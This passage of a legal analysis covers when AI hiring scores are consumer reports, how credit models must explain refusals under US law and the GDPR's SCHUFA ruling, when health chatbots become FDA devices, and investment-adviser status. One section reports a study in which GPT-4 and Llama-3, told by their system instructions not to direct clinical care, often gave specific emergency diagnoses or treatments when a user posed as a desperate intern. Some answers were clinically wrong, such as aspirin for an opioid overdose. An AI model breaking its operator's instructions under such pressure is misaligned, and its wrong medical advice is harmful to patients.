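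These arguments suggest how the law might apply to other suppliers. A company that installs a program on the employer's computers and never sees an applicant's data is close to the seller in the FTC's advice. A company that runs the program on its own servers, but rates only what the applicant and employer submitted, may be evaluating information, though it assembles little. ZwillGen's lawyers think a court could treat such a system much like an employer's internal scoring if the employer provided most of the data. A company that adds material from elsewhere begins to resemble the businesses Congress had in mind. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill, he described a firm with files on 45 million people that recorded their drinking and adultery, largely from conversations with neighbours.

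### The circular of 2024

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to settle part of this question with a circular on "background dossiers and algorithmic scores" in employment. In the Bureau's view, a company selling scores to employers could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it used data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score, including other employers and public sources. This test matches the distinction between a tool and an agency fairly closely, and it would cover Eightfold if the allegations about outside data are true.

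The Bureau also said that a company could meet the definition by collecting consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers. Almost any AI hiring product is trained on people's data, so a company could be an agency because of how it built its model, even if it rated an applicant using only their own application form. The statute leaves room for this reading, since the "information on consumers" that an agency assembles needn't concern the same person as the report. A supplier could answer that training data stripped of names is no longer information "on" anyone. Eightfold advertises that its training data is "aggregated" and "anonymized".

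The Bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, as Built In reported, so neither test is now an official position. *Scoring Applicants?*, a law firm's February 2026 article in National Law Review, presents the circular as possible regulatory support for the applicants without mentioning the withdrawal. A judge may still find the circular's reasoning convincing. Courts seem more likely to accept the test based on outside data than the one based on training, because it is closer to what credit bureaus do.

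### What 10,000 scores could cost

Suppose a supplier rates 10,000 applicants and sends every rating to an employer without the required certification. At one violation per applicant, statutory damages would be $1 million to $10 million. But Kistler and Bhaumik read the Act as allowing $100 to $1,000 for each violation, not for each person. If a court agreed and also counted a failure to tell the employer its duties as a second violation for each applicant, the range would double, to $2 million–$20 million.

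The applicants must first prove that the ratings are consumer reports and that the supplier is a consumer reporting agency, and they may succeed for only some of the ratings. If a court held that a rating counts only when it draws on outside data, and 3,000 of the 10,000 did, damages for one violation each would fall to between $300,000 and $3 million. The class that Kistler and Bhaumik propose is also limited to people who were rated as applicants. Eightfold advertises profiles of more than a billion people, but the class would exclude anyone whose profile was only used to train the model.

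The violation must also be wilful. A company that was only negligent owes actual damages, so an applicant would need to prove a loss that the violation caused. That is difficult when hundreds of people applied for the same job and the employer gave no reasons. If 50 of the 10,000 could each prove a loss of $5,000, the total would be $250,000.

A company acts wilfully if it knows that it is breaking the Act, or if it runs a risk of doing so much greater than the risk that comes with mere carelessness. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court found no wilful violation where the text was unclear and neither the appeals courts nor the FTC had issued guidance that might have warned the company. Eightfold can point to the FTC staff's advice about software sellers, which appeals judges briefly agreed with in 2019. Kistler and Bhaumik rely on the 2024 circular and argue that the Act's own words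 were clear enough. But the applications they describe in most detail date from December 2025, after the Bureau had withdrawn the circular. People whom Eightfold rated while the circular was in force may have a stronger claim that it knew the risk.

Moving the case to federal court added another condition, because federal courts can award damages only to people who have suffered a concrete injury. The class's lawyers would have to show that every member who receives money was harmed by more than a missing form. An applicant can meet this test without having lost a particular sum of money. Someone whose inaccurate rating went to an employer has a much better argument than someone whose rating was accurate and who got the job.

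The loser may also have to pay the other side's lawyers, which can make even a small claim expensive to defend. In *Zabriskie*, the trial judge awarded the couple more than $650,000 in legal fees on top of the jury's $30,000, but the appeals court cancelled both awards. California's law also sets a minimum award of $10,000 for an individual who sues, ten times the top federal figure for one violation.

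The first supplier to lose a case over the definition of "consumer report" may avoid most of this by showing that its reading of the Act was reasonable. That defence would be much weaker for any supplier that kept selling scores in the same way after an appeals court had ruled against it.

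## When does an AI score or refusal count as a "decision"?

Some laws apply when someone makes a decision about a person, even if no consumer report was involved. Software can make it hard to tell when the decision happens, because a model may produce a score, a rule may compare it with a cut-off, and an employee may then press a button. Under US credit law, the decision is the last step, the lender's refusal. The EU's highest court has held that the score itself can be the decision.

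### What counts as adverse action

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain any "adverse action" they take. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lists three kinds of adverse action, quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B*. The first is refusing to lend roughly the amount, or on roughly the terms, that the applicant asked for, unless the applicant accepts a different offer. The second is closing an account or worsening its terms, unless the change affects substantially all accounts of that class. The third is refusing a higher credit limit to someone who applied for one.

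Suppose a bank's model reviews 100,000 card accounts overnight and lowers the limit for 4,000 customers who have always paid on time. Each reduction is adverse action, although none of the customers applied for anything and no employee looked at their accounts. If the bank lowered every limit, it would probably not have to explain the reductions.

Regulation B also excludes some decisions from its definition of adverse action. Under the CFPB's text of the rule, closing the account of someone currently in default is not adverse action, though a lender generally must notify a customer whose account it closes over a past default. Most refusals at the point of sale are also excluded, so a card issuer usually doesn't have to send a notice when a fraud model blocks a payment in a shop. Under the CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.2*, refusing to refinance a loan is adverse action, and so is closing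 a card account because the customer has moved out of the issuer's area, unless the card agreement expressly allowed it.

The official commentary, reproduced by the Federal Reserve, applies the law to "all methods of credit evaluation", whether a person exercises judgement or a system calculates a score. But a low score alone is not adverse action. A model could score any number of people for a bank, and the duty would arise only when the bank refused one of them.

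### Who is the creditor?

The duty to explain falls on a "creditor", which Regulation B, in the text published by eCFR, defines as someone who "regularly participates in a credit decision, including setting the terms". That can include companies that never lend money. If a technology firm's model approves or refuses every application to a small bank, and the firm chose the cut-off, the firm seems to participate in the bank's decisions. A firm that sells only a score and leaves the bank to decide how to use it has a better argument that it merely supplies information. A company that only refers applicants to lenders is a creditor under the rules against discrimination and discouragement, but doesn't have to explain a lender's refusal.

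The official commentary to Regulation B says that "creditor" may include a potential buyer of the loan who influences the decision by indicating whether it would buy. This could describe Fannie Mae. In *Zabriskie*, its role as a loan buyer helped keep it outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the same role could help make it a creditor under Regulation B.

### Specific reasons from a model

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor that takes adverse action to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough under Regulation B. Applicants need to know what counted against them to correct a mistake or recognize possible discrimination, and they can't learn that from being told only that their score was too low.

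The reasons for a refusal are easy to find in an old-fashioned scoring system, which awards points for each factor, such as years in a job. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reporting the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The lender may instead use the average among all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and the commentary allows both.

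Many AI models don't give each factor its own points, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. A lender can approximate the reasons for a refusal by changing one fact at a time and running the model again. Suppose an applicant scores 61 and the cut-off is 70. The score would be 72 with debts of 30% of income instead of 45%, 68 without a late payment last year, and 66 with a five-year credit history instead of an eight-month one. The lender might then report heavy debts, a late payment and a short history, in that order. But changing the last two facts together might raise the score to 75, which a test of one fact at a time would miss. The lender's notice may therefore look specific but give a poor account of the refusal.

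The CFPB issued two circulars on this problem. In the first, from 2022, it said that a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarised it. In the second, numbered 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking a reason from the government's sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with its circular on employment scores, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

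According to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal covered 67 documents and was "not necessarily final". In the meantime, the Bureau is not to enforce or rely on the documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which supports lawyers who represent consumers, points out in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the Bureau didn't question any of their conclusions in the notice. The NCLC (2025) has also advised those lawyers on how to keep using the documents in court.

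The withdrawal matters less for credit refusals than for employment scores. The employment circular adopted one reading of a disputed definition, while the circulars on refusals mostly applied duties that the Act and Regulation B already state. A lender that wanted an exception for models nobody can explain would have to persuade a court that the phrase "specific reasons" allows one. That would be difficult, because under the Act a refusal triggers the duty regardless of how the lender reached it.

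### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR also entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

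A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. Eightfold makes a similar argument about employers in its American case.

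The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to a German court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment, the CJEU held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The judges split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says it may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant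 because, according to the German court, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

The judges then considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ an explanation, because it wouldn't have made a decision. The lender might have to give one, if its refusal was automated, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA's scoring would also fall outside the limits in Article 22, although it largely settled whether people got loans. The judges called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and read "decision" broadly to avoid it.

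Under the judgment, Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, so SCHUFA could legally produce its credit scores only under one of the three exceptions. German law might supply one by authorising the scoring, but the German court doubted that it did, because the relevant statute covers how companies use a score and not how an agency produces it.

The judgment's main weakness is that the same score can be a decision at one bank and not at another, a problem Nathan Genicot raises in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how heavily each business will rely on the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. He notes that the American Fair Credit Reporting Act already makes agencies disclose credit scores and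 the main factors behind them, however the scores are later used.

That Act nevertheless treats the lender as the one making the decision. A lender that refuses someone because of a consumer report must tell them that the reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA said much the same about its own scores. American credit law mostly avoids the gap that worried the European judges because it requires the lender to give reasons for every refusal. A lender that buys scores therefore also has to buy enough information to explain them.

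### What the explanation must contain

In February 2025 the CJEU decided how much a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). In 2019 an Austrian court had ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must give CK meaningful information or properly justify withholding it. The company added nothing to what it had told CK before, and the enforcement authority found this sufficient.

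The full judgment, published by BAILII, shows why CK kept pursuing the matter. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated CK as unable to afford €10 a month.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to a plain-language explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A company can't meet this duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The CFPB's withdrawn circular took the same position on complexity, but in the EU that position now comes from a court whose interpretation binds national courts.

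The judges suggested it could be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The applicant with a score of 61 could learn that the bank would have approved the loan if debts had been 30% of income. An American notice could simply list the reason as too much debt relative to income. The European explanation would be more useful to someone deciding whether to pay off a loan and apply again, although with a complex model, several changes might have reversed the refusal.

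Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company that wants to withhold information from an applicant on this ground must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

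### One refusal, two possible decisions

Suppose a credit agency, not the bank, had given the applicant the score of 61. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone below 70. A clerk opens the file, looks at it for two minutes and refuses the loan. In Europe, the applicant's rights depend on which of these steps counts as the decision.

| | If the score is the decision | If the clerk's refusal is the decision |
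|---|---|---|
| Who made it | The credit agency | The bank |
| Was it solely automated? | Yes, because the clerk acted afterwards | No, if the clerk really considered the application |
| Does Article 22 apply? | Yes | Only if the clerk's review was a formality |
| Who must explain how the score was calculated? | The agency | Nobody, if the clerk's review was real |

The applicant could still ask the agency for the personal data it holds and ask it to correct any errors, because those rights don't depend on an automated decision.

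One can reasonably argue that the clerk makes the decision. The bank chose the cut-off and could have ignored the score, while the agency may not know that the bank treats 70 as a strict limit. It seems odd for one company's duties to change because another adopted a stricter policy. But the agency knows how it calculated the score, and it profits from selling scores that banks rely on. The CJEU's answer therefore seems better on the narrow question of who should explain the score.

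Where the decision occurs matters less under American credit law, because Regulation B covers refusals by people as well as by machines. The bank must give the applicant specific reasons however long a clerk spent on the file, even if no clerk looked at it. This protection is limited to credit, and American employers have no general federal duty to explain a rejection.

### Does a human final say change anything?

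Under Regulation B, the clerk can change which reasons the bank has to give for refusing a loan. If the clerk refuses because a payslip looks forged, the bank has to give that reason, even if the model would have refused the loan anyway because of the applicant's debts.

In Europe, a clerk's review takes a score outside Article 22 only if the bank doesn't rely on the score too heavily. If 1,000 applicants fall below the cut-off and clerks approve 10 of them, the bank refuses 99%, which sounds like the CJEU's "almost all cases". If clerks approve 300, the score looks like one factor among several. The court gave no percentage, so lawyers can only guess where between these figures the line falls.

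The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision, so it did not have to ask whether a clerk's later review stopped the refusal from being "solely" automated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement didn't matter because the people at the banks followed the scores. That is a fair account of the result, but the CJEU did not examine how any clerk had reviewed an application. It relied on the German court's finding about the banks, and the question it answered already assumed that the lender relied strongly on the score.

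The finding that banks refused "in almost all cases" is also weak evidence that clerks defer to scores. It is one court's description of lending practice, not a measurement, and a careful clerk with an accurate score would refuse most low scorers too. The cases that matter are those where the score is wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 low scores include someone else's debts, and everyone else deserves to be refused. If clerks catch 40 of the mistakes, the bank refuses 96% of applicants, and if they catch only two, it refuses 99.8%. A court that looked only at refusal rates might treat both banks the same, although review protects most of the wrongly scored applicants at the first bank and almost none at the second.

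A better test would be what the clerk could see and do. European data protection authorities take roughly this approach in guidelines that the CJEU cited in the Dun & Bradstreet case. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider all the relevant data. A clerk who sees only the number 61 and the cut-off cannot discover that the file includes somebody else's debts, however long the review lasts.

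A human review may count for more when a bank runs its own model. The CJEU was concerned about a gap that arose because one company held the explanation for the score and another refused the loan. A bank that does both can explain its own score, so a court has less reason to treat the score as a separate decision. But the CJEU's reading of "decision" didn't depend on there being two companies, so a bank that relied on a two-minute review would be taking a risk.

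Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider package on data law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states seemed to drop that change, according to EDRi's March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Tomas Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament aims to settle its position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. Until they adopt one, Article 22 applies as the CJEU read it in *SCHUFA*.

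## When does software that answers health questions become a medical device?

A program that answers health questions is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease and no exclusion applies. The exclusion that matters most for AI covers some software that advises health professionals, but not software that advises patients. A program that lists possible diagnoses can therefore be a device when patients use it, even if an identical program for doctors would not be.

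### The definition and the maker's purpose

Section 201(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, including its parts and accessories, that is intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. An article that achieves its main purpose through chemical action in the body doesn't count. The list of articles doesn't mention software, but the FDA has long regulated programs that fit the rest of the definition. Congress effectively accepted this in 2016 when it excluded certain software functions from the definition, which it wouldn't have needed to do if no software could be a device.

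Under an FDA regulation, a product's intended use depends on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling, so a company's private hopes don't matter. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's words, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances can include knowledge that people use the product for a purpose the company never advertised.

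Even if a company describes its chatbot only as a general assistant, an advertisement that shows a parent asking about a child's rash is evidence of a medical purpose. The chatbot's design is also evidence if it includes a feature that asks users about chest pain, age and smoking and then estimates their chance of a heart attack. Selling the chatbot to emergency departments would be evidence from circumstances. The company's knowledge that many users ask about their symptoms would be too, but this evidence is weaker because people ask a general assistant about almost everything.

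In 2025 the FDA relied on the design of a product in a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband. WHOOP presented its blood-pressure feature as a wellness tool, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a post on a blog about FDA law, describes that argument as having been "on thin ice". The FDA largely abandoned the argument in January 2026. Its new guidance on wellness products allows a wristband to estimate blood pressure without FDA review if the maker intends the figures only for wellness, doesn't use them to guide treatment, and meets several other conditions. A maker's claims about such a product now matter more than they did in 2025.

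### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a medical device. They include hospital administration and encouraging a healthy lifestyle without any link to disease. The fifth kind is certain clinical decision support software, which must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E). The FDA's most recent guidance on how it interprets these criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The exclusion applies to each function separately, so one product can contain some functions that are devices and others that are not.

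The first criterion is that the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body. The FDA counts an ordinary photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, such as checking a mole for signs of cancer. A single blood-glucose result is not a pattern, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are, and the FDA accepts that there is a continuum between the two.

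The second criterion requires the software to work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines or published studies. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to show that this information is relevant to the patient's care. A program that predicts heart disease would fail this criterion if it also used genetic variants with no established link to the diagnosis.

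The third criterion requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The FDA interprets this as offering options and leaving the choice to the professional. A list of treatments meets the criterion, even if the software ranks them, but "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. This distinction is easy to get around. A maker could list its program's preferred drug first, followed by two weaker alternatives, and a busy doctor might take the first.

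Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what information the software needs, how they developed and tested the algorithm, and what data they used. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA is concerned about *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when they are in a hurry.

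This last criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The guidance never mentions generative AI, and refers only to "AI/ML techniques" as one method a maker might describe. At a public briefing in March 2026, an FDA official was asked about large language models and said that a function using one may meet the criterion if the professional can sufficiently review the basis for its recommendations, according to the transcript, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

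The "basis" of a language model's answer could mean the sources the answer cites or the process that produced it. A doctor can check whether a cited guideline supports the recommended drug, but can't easily check why the model chose that guideline or whether it influenced the answer at all. The FDA covers both meanings by recommending identifiable sources and an account of how the software applied its logic to the patient.

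One of the FDA's examples suggests that sources alone may not be enough. The program in the example recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is a device because doctors can't see which information it considered, which variables most influenced the result, or whether the training and test data were independent. A product built on a general-purpose model would have a similar problem if the model's developer didn't disclose the training data, unless the product's maker could show that doctors didn't need it to judge the recommendation.

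The Secretary of Health and Human Services can still classify a software function that meets all four criteria as a medical device if the Secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The public must first have a period to comment.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's September 2022 guidance, software that gave a professional one answer instead of a list of options was a device, and a risk score for a specific disease was a diagnostic output that failed the third criterion. The FDA deleted both statements in January 2026 but did not decide that such software meets the third criterion. It announced enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic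 based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use, and one that estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant.

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that it isn't clear why the FDA didn't widen its reading of the third criterion, since the result for developers is the same for now. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), many people believe the FDA's reading went beyond what Congress intended. Since *Loper Bright*, a court wouldn't have to accept that reading, and a maker could argue that the criterion covers software that gives a single recommendation. However, a maker that benefits from enforcement discretion has little reason to sue.

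Covington also notes that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Suppose a program always names one antibiotic. That may be the only suitable drug for one patient, while another patient may have three suitable options. Under a strict reading, the discretion would cover the program's answer for the first patient but not the second. The FDA probably doesn't mean this, since its antibiotic example describes a program rather than a single patient, but the guidance doesn't rule out that reading.

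The FDA also now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, rather than under the third as in its old guidance. The change matters because enforcement discretion excuses software only for failing the third. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can qualify for that discretion, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion and remains a device that the FDA intends to regulate. At the March briefing, the FDA added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours necessarily fails. It is unclear how the fourth criterion applies to software that predicts events over a few days.

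Companies may also find the fourth criterion easier to meet, because the FDA now accepts a summary of the software's method at a level of detail that suits the user. This helps makers of complex or proprietary models, but doctors may learn less about how the software works.

Under the new guidance, the FDA still holds that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Other policies, such as the one for low-risk wellness products, may exempt some of this software from enforcement.

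### Three outputs

The table applies the FDA's reading of the criteria to a list of treatment options with citations, an interpretation of a heart trace (electrocardiogram, or ECG), and a diagnosis that software gives a patient who types in their symptoms.

| Criterion | Cited treatment list for a doctor | Reading of a heart trace | Diagnosis for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Meets it | Fails, because the trace is a pattern | Meets it |
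| Medical information | Meets it | Fails | Meets it |
| Recommendations to a professional | Meets it | Fails if the software names a specific disorder | Fails, because the user is a patient |
| Basis a professional can review | Depends on the sources and the time available | Makes no difference | Fails, because no professional is involved |
| Result | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis | Device | Device if the maker intends it for diagnosis |

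Two of the FDA's examples show what the treatment list needs. A program that lists options for kidney failure is not a device if it identifies the guidelines it uses, explains how the patient matches them, and reports missing information. A program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies is a device, because it doesn't supply the full studies or show which of them best match the patient. A language model that invented its references would not meet the requirements either, because a doctor can't review studies that don't exist.

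Under the FDA's guidance, software that analyses an ECG (a heart trace) to detect an irregular rhythm is a device, even if a cardiologist checks every result. But once a cardiologist has written that the trace shows atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, that written finding is medical information. Software that uses it to produce a ranked list of treatments can fall outside the definition of a device.

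General-purpose models make this distinction harder to apply, because a doctor can upload a picture of the trace to a chatbot whose developer never offered it for reading traces. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* tested such models on children's traces and warned that using the models for a medical purpose may trigger device rules.

A diagnosis given to a patient fails the third criterion, however accurate or well sourced it is. The FDA's enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation probably doesn't apply, because all the agency's examples involve a professional who considers the result. But software that fails the criteria is a device only if it also meets the definition in section 201(h), which depends on the maker's purpose. A company that sells a symptom checker has shown a medical purpose, while a company whose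 general chatbot answers a question about symptoms may not have. Whether the chatbot is also practising medicine without a licence is a separate question under state law.

### Can a developer tell a model not to act like a device?

A company might try to keep a model outside the definition by instructing it to give only general support. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. It could only support a health professional and must not replace or direct the professional's judgement, for example by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency.

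The researchers used scenarios from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each one, they first asked the model about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, the user claimed to be a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran every scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. They then added 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions and repeated the test.

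Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules, though Llama-3 sometimes began to break them, then replaced its text with a refusal. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, and the 48 examples did not change these overall rates. After the intern's plea, GPT-4's rate fell from 80% with the short instructions to 68% with the examples, while Llama-3's rose from 36% to 76%. The examples seemed to help GPT-4 and hurt Llama-3, but 25 answers are too few to be confident about either effect.

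Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own table. In it, Llama-3 recommends aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose, but aspirin treats neither. The table also lists aspirin for a stroke, where doctors normally wait for a scan to rule out bleeding. Other answers broke the rules in ways many people would welcome, such as recommending naloxone, which bystanders can give to reverse an opioid overdose. The researchers note that the FDA has no category for software that helps bystanders.

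The study measured what the models produced, but the definition of a device depends on what the maker intended, so a device-like answer doesn't make GPT-4 a device. The researchers list this among the study's limitations. Their results are more useful to a company that has already chosen to sell a clinical product. Such a company couldn't have relied on instructions alone to keep these models within the four criteria.

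The percentages are weak evidence about current products because the researchers tested 2024 versions of models that newer ones have since replaced. The legal standard has also changed since the 2022 guidance they used, so some single recommendations that counted as device-like then might now fall under enforcement discretion. The emergency answers would not, because urgent decisions still fail the fourth criterion.

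In the same study, the researchers also wrote that the FDA didn't regulate most language models because the models came with disclaimers against medical use. That explanation is now weaker, because *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in only 0.97% of language models' outputs in 2025, down from 26.3% in 2022.

### What the FDA has done about general-purpose chatbots

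The FDA distinguishes between a general-purpose model and a medical product that uses it. In a paper on generative AI for mental health, the FDA wrote that the general-purpose or "foundation" models behind mental health products "may not themselves be medical devices". It described "AI therapists" as a new kind of medical device and mentioned general-purpose products separately. On this view, a company that builds a therapy chatbot on someone else's model could be a device maker even if the model's developer is not.

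In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told Fox Business that companies could offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, Becker's Hospital Review reported. That phrase isn't in the statute, and it doesn't separate devices from other software very well, because a diagnosis is also information. The interview also doesn't bind the agency, which had an acting commissioner by August.

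Critics want the FDA to treat some consumer chatbots as devices. Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, a health product from OpenAI, includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should intervene. They infer this intended use largely from what the product does, much as the FDA did with WHOOP. Their argument would have been easier to make before the FDA changed its approach to wellness products.

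The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but apparently none that used generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In March the agency gave a "breakthrough" designation to a generative AI product that RecovryAI makes for patients. The designation can speed up review, but it doesn't allow the company to sell the product.

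In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper describes a framework that would base the FDA's expectations on how independently a product acts and how clinically significant its output is, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is also considering competence tests that broadly resemble how human clinicians qualify. For a chatbot that answers many kinds of questions, such tests could work better than a review of one narrow use.

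The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is mostly about how to regulate products that are already devices, which leaves open when a general-purpose chatbot becomes one. The agency states on its page for the paper that it isn't proposing a policy change or addressing whether it would need new legal powers. The definition still came up in the public comments, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to use "device" for tools that fall outside the statutory definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

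The comment period closed on 19 October with hundreds of submissions from patients, health-care providers and companies. In November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA plans to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices.

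## When is an AI system's answer investment advice?

The Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as someone who is paid to give advice about securities, such as shares and bonds, as a regular business. A company that charges for a chatbot comes close to meeting all three parts of this definition. Whether the Act covers the company therefore depends largely on whether the publisher's exclusion, which keeps newspapers and newsletters outside the Act, still applies when software writes a different answer for each reader. Companies whose AI agents place trades might also be brokers.

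### Compensation, regular business and securities

The definition of an investment adviser has two branches. One covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about what securities are worth or whether to buy or sell them, "either directly or through publications or writings". The other covers anyone who, for compensation and as part of a regular business, issues analyses or reports about securities. This second branch doesn't require a client, so a company whose model writes a daily report on 500 shares could meet it without answering any investor's question.

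Plaze's 2006 outline of the Act defines compensation broadly as any economic benefit, including a fee for a larger package of services or a payment from someone other than the person who gets the advice. A $20 monthly subscription to a general chatbot could therefore count, even though nobody pays separately for the stock tips. So could a commission that a broker pays the chatbot company for referring customers. *SEC v. Amah* left open whether having paying subscribers also makes a company an adviser to its free users.

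Advice need not be the company's main business. According to Plaze, it is enough that a company presents itself as an adviser, charges separately for advice, or gives specific advice on more than rare occasions. If a chatbot has 100 million users a week and one in 1,000 asks whether to buy a particular share, the company gives 100,000 such answers a week. That is hardly rare, but the answers are a tiny part of what the product does, and a court could reasonably put more weight on either fact.

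The securities element is easy to meet because the advice doesn't have to name a company. Telling someone to hold fewer shares and more bonds is enough. A disclaimer such as "this is not financial advice" doesn't change this, because the element depends on what the advice is about. At most, the disclaimer helps a company argue that it never presented itself as an adviser.

The Act also excludes banks, brokers whose advice is incidental to their trading business and who receive no special payment for it, and lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose advice is incidental to their profession. None of these exclusions obviously fits an AI company, so the remaining possibility is the exclusion for publishers.

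### Lowe v. SEC

The publisher's exclusion covers any genuine newspaper, news magazine or "business or financial publication of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court explained it in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran an investment management company and had several criminal convictions, including one for taking a client's money. After the SEC revoked the company's registration in 1981, Lowe kept publishing newsletters that commented on the markets and recommended shares, and the SEC sued to stop him.

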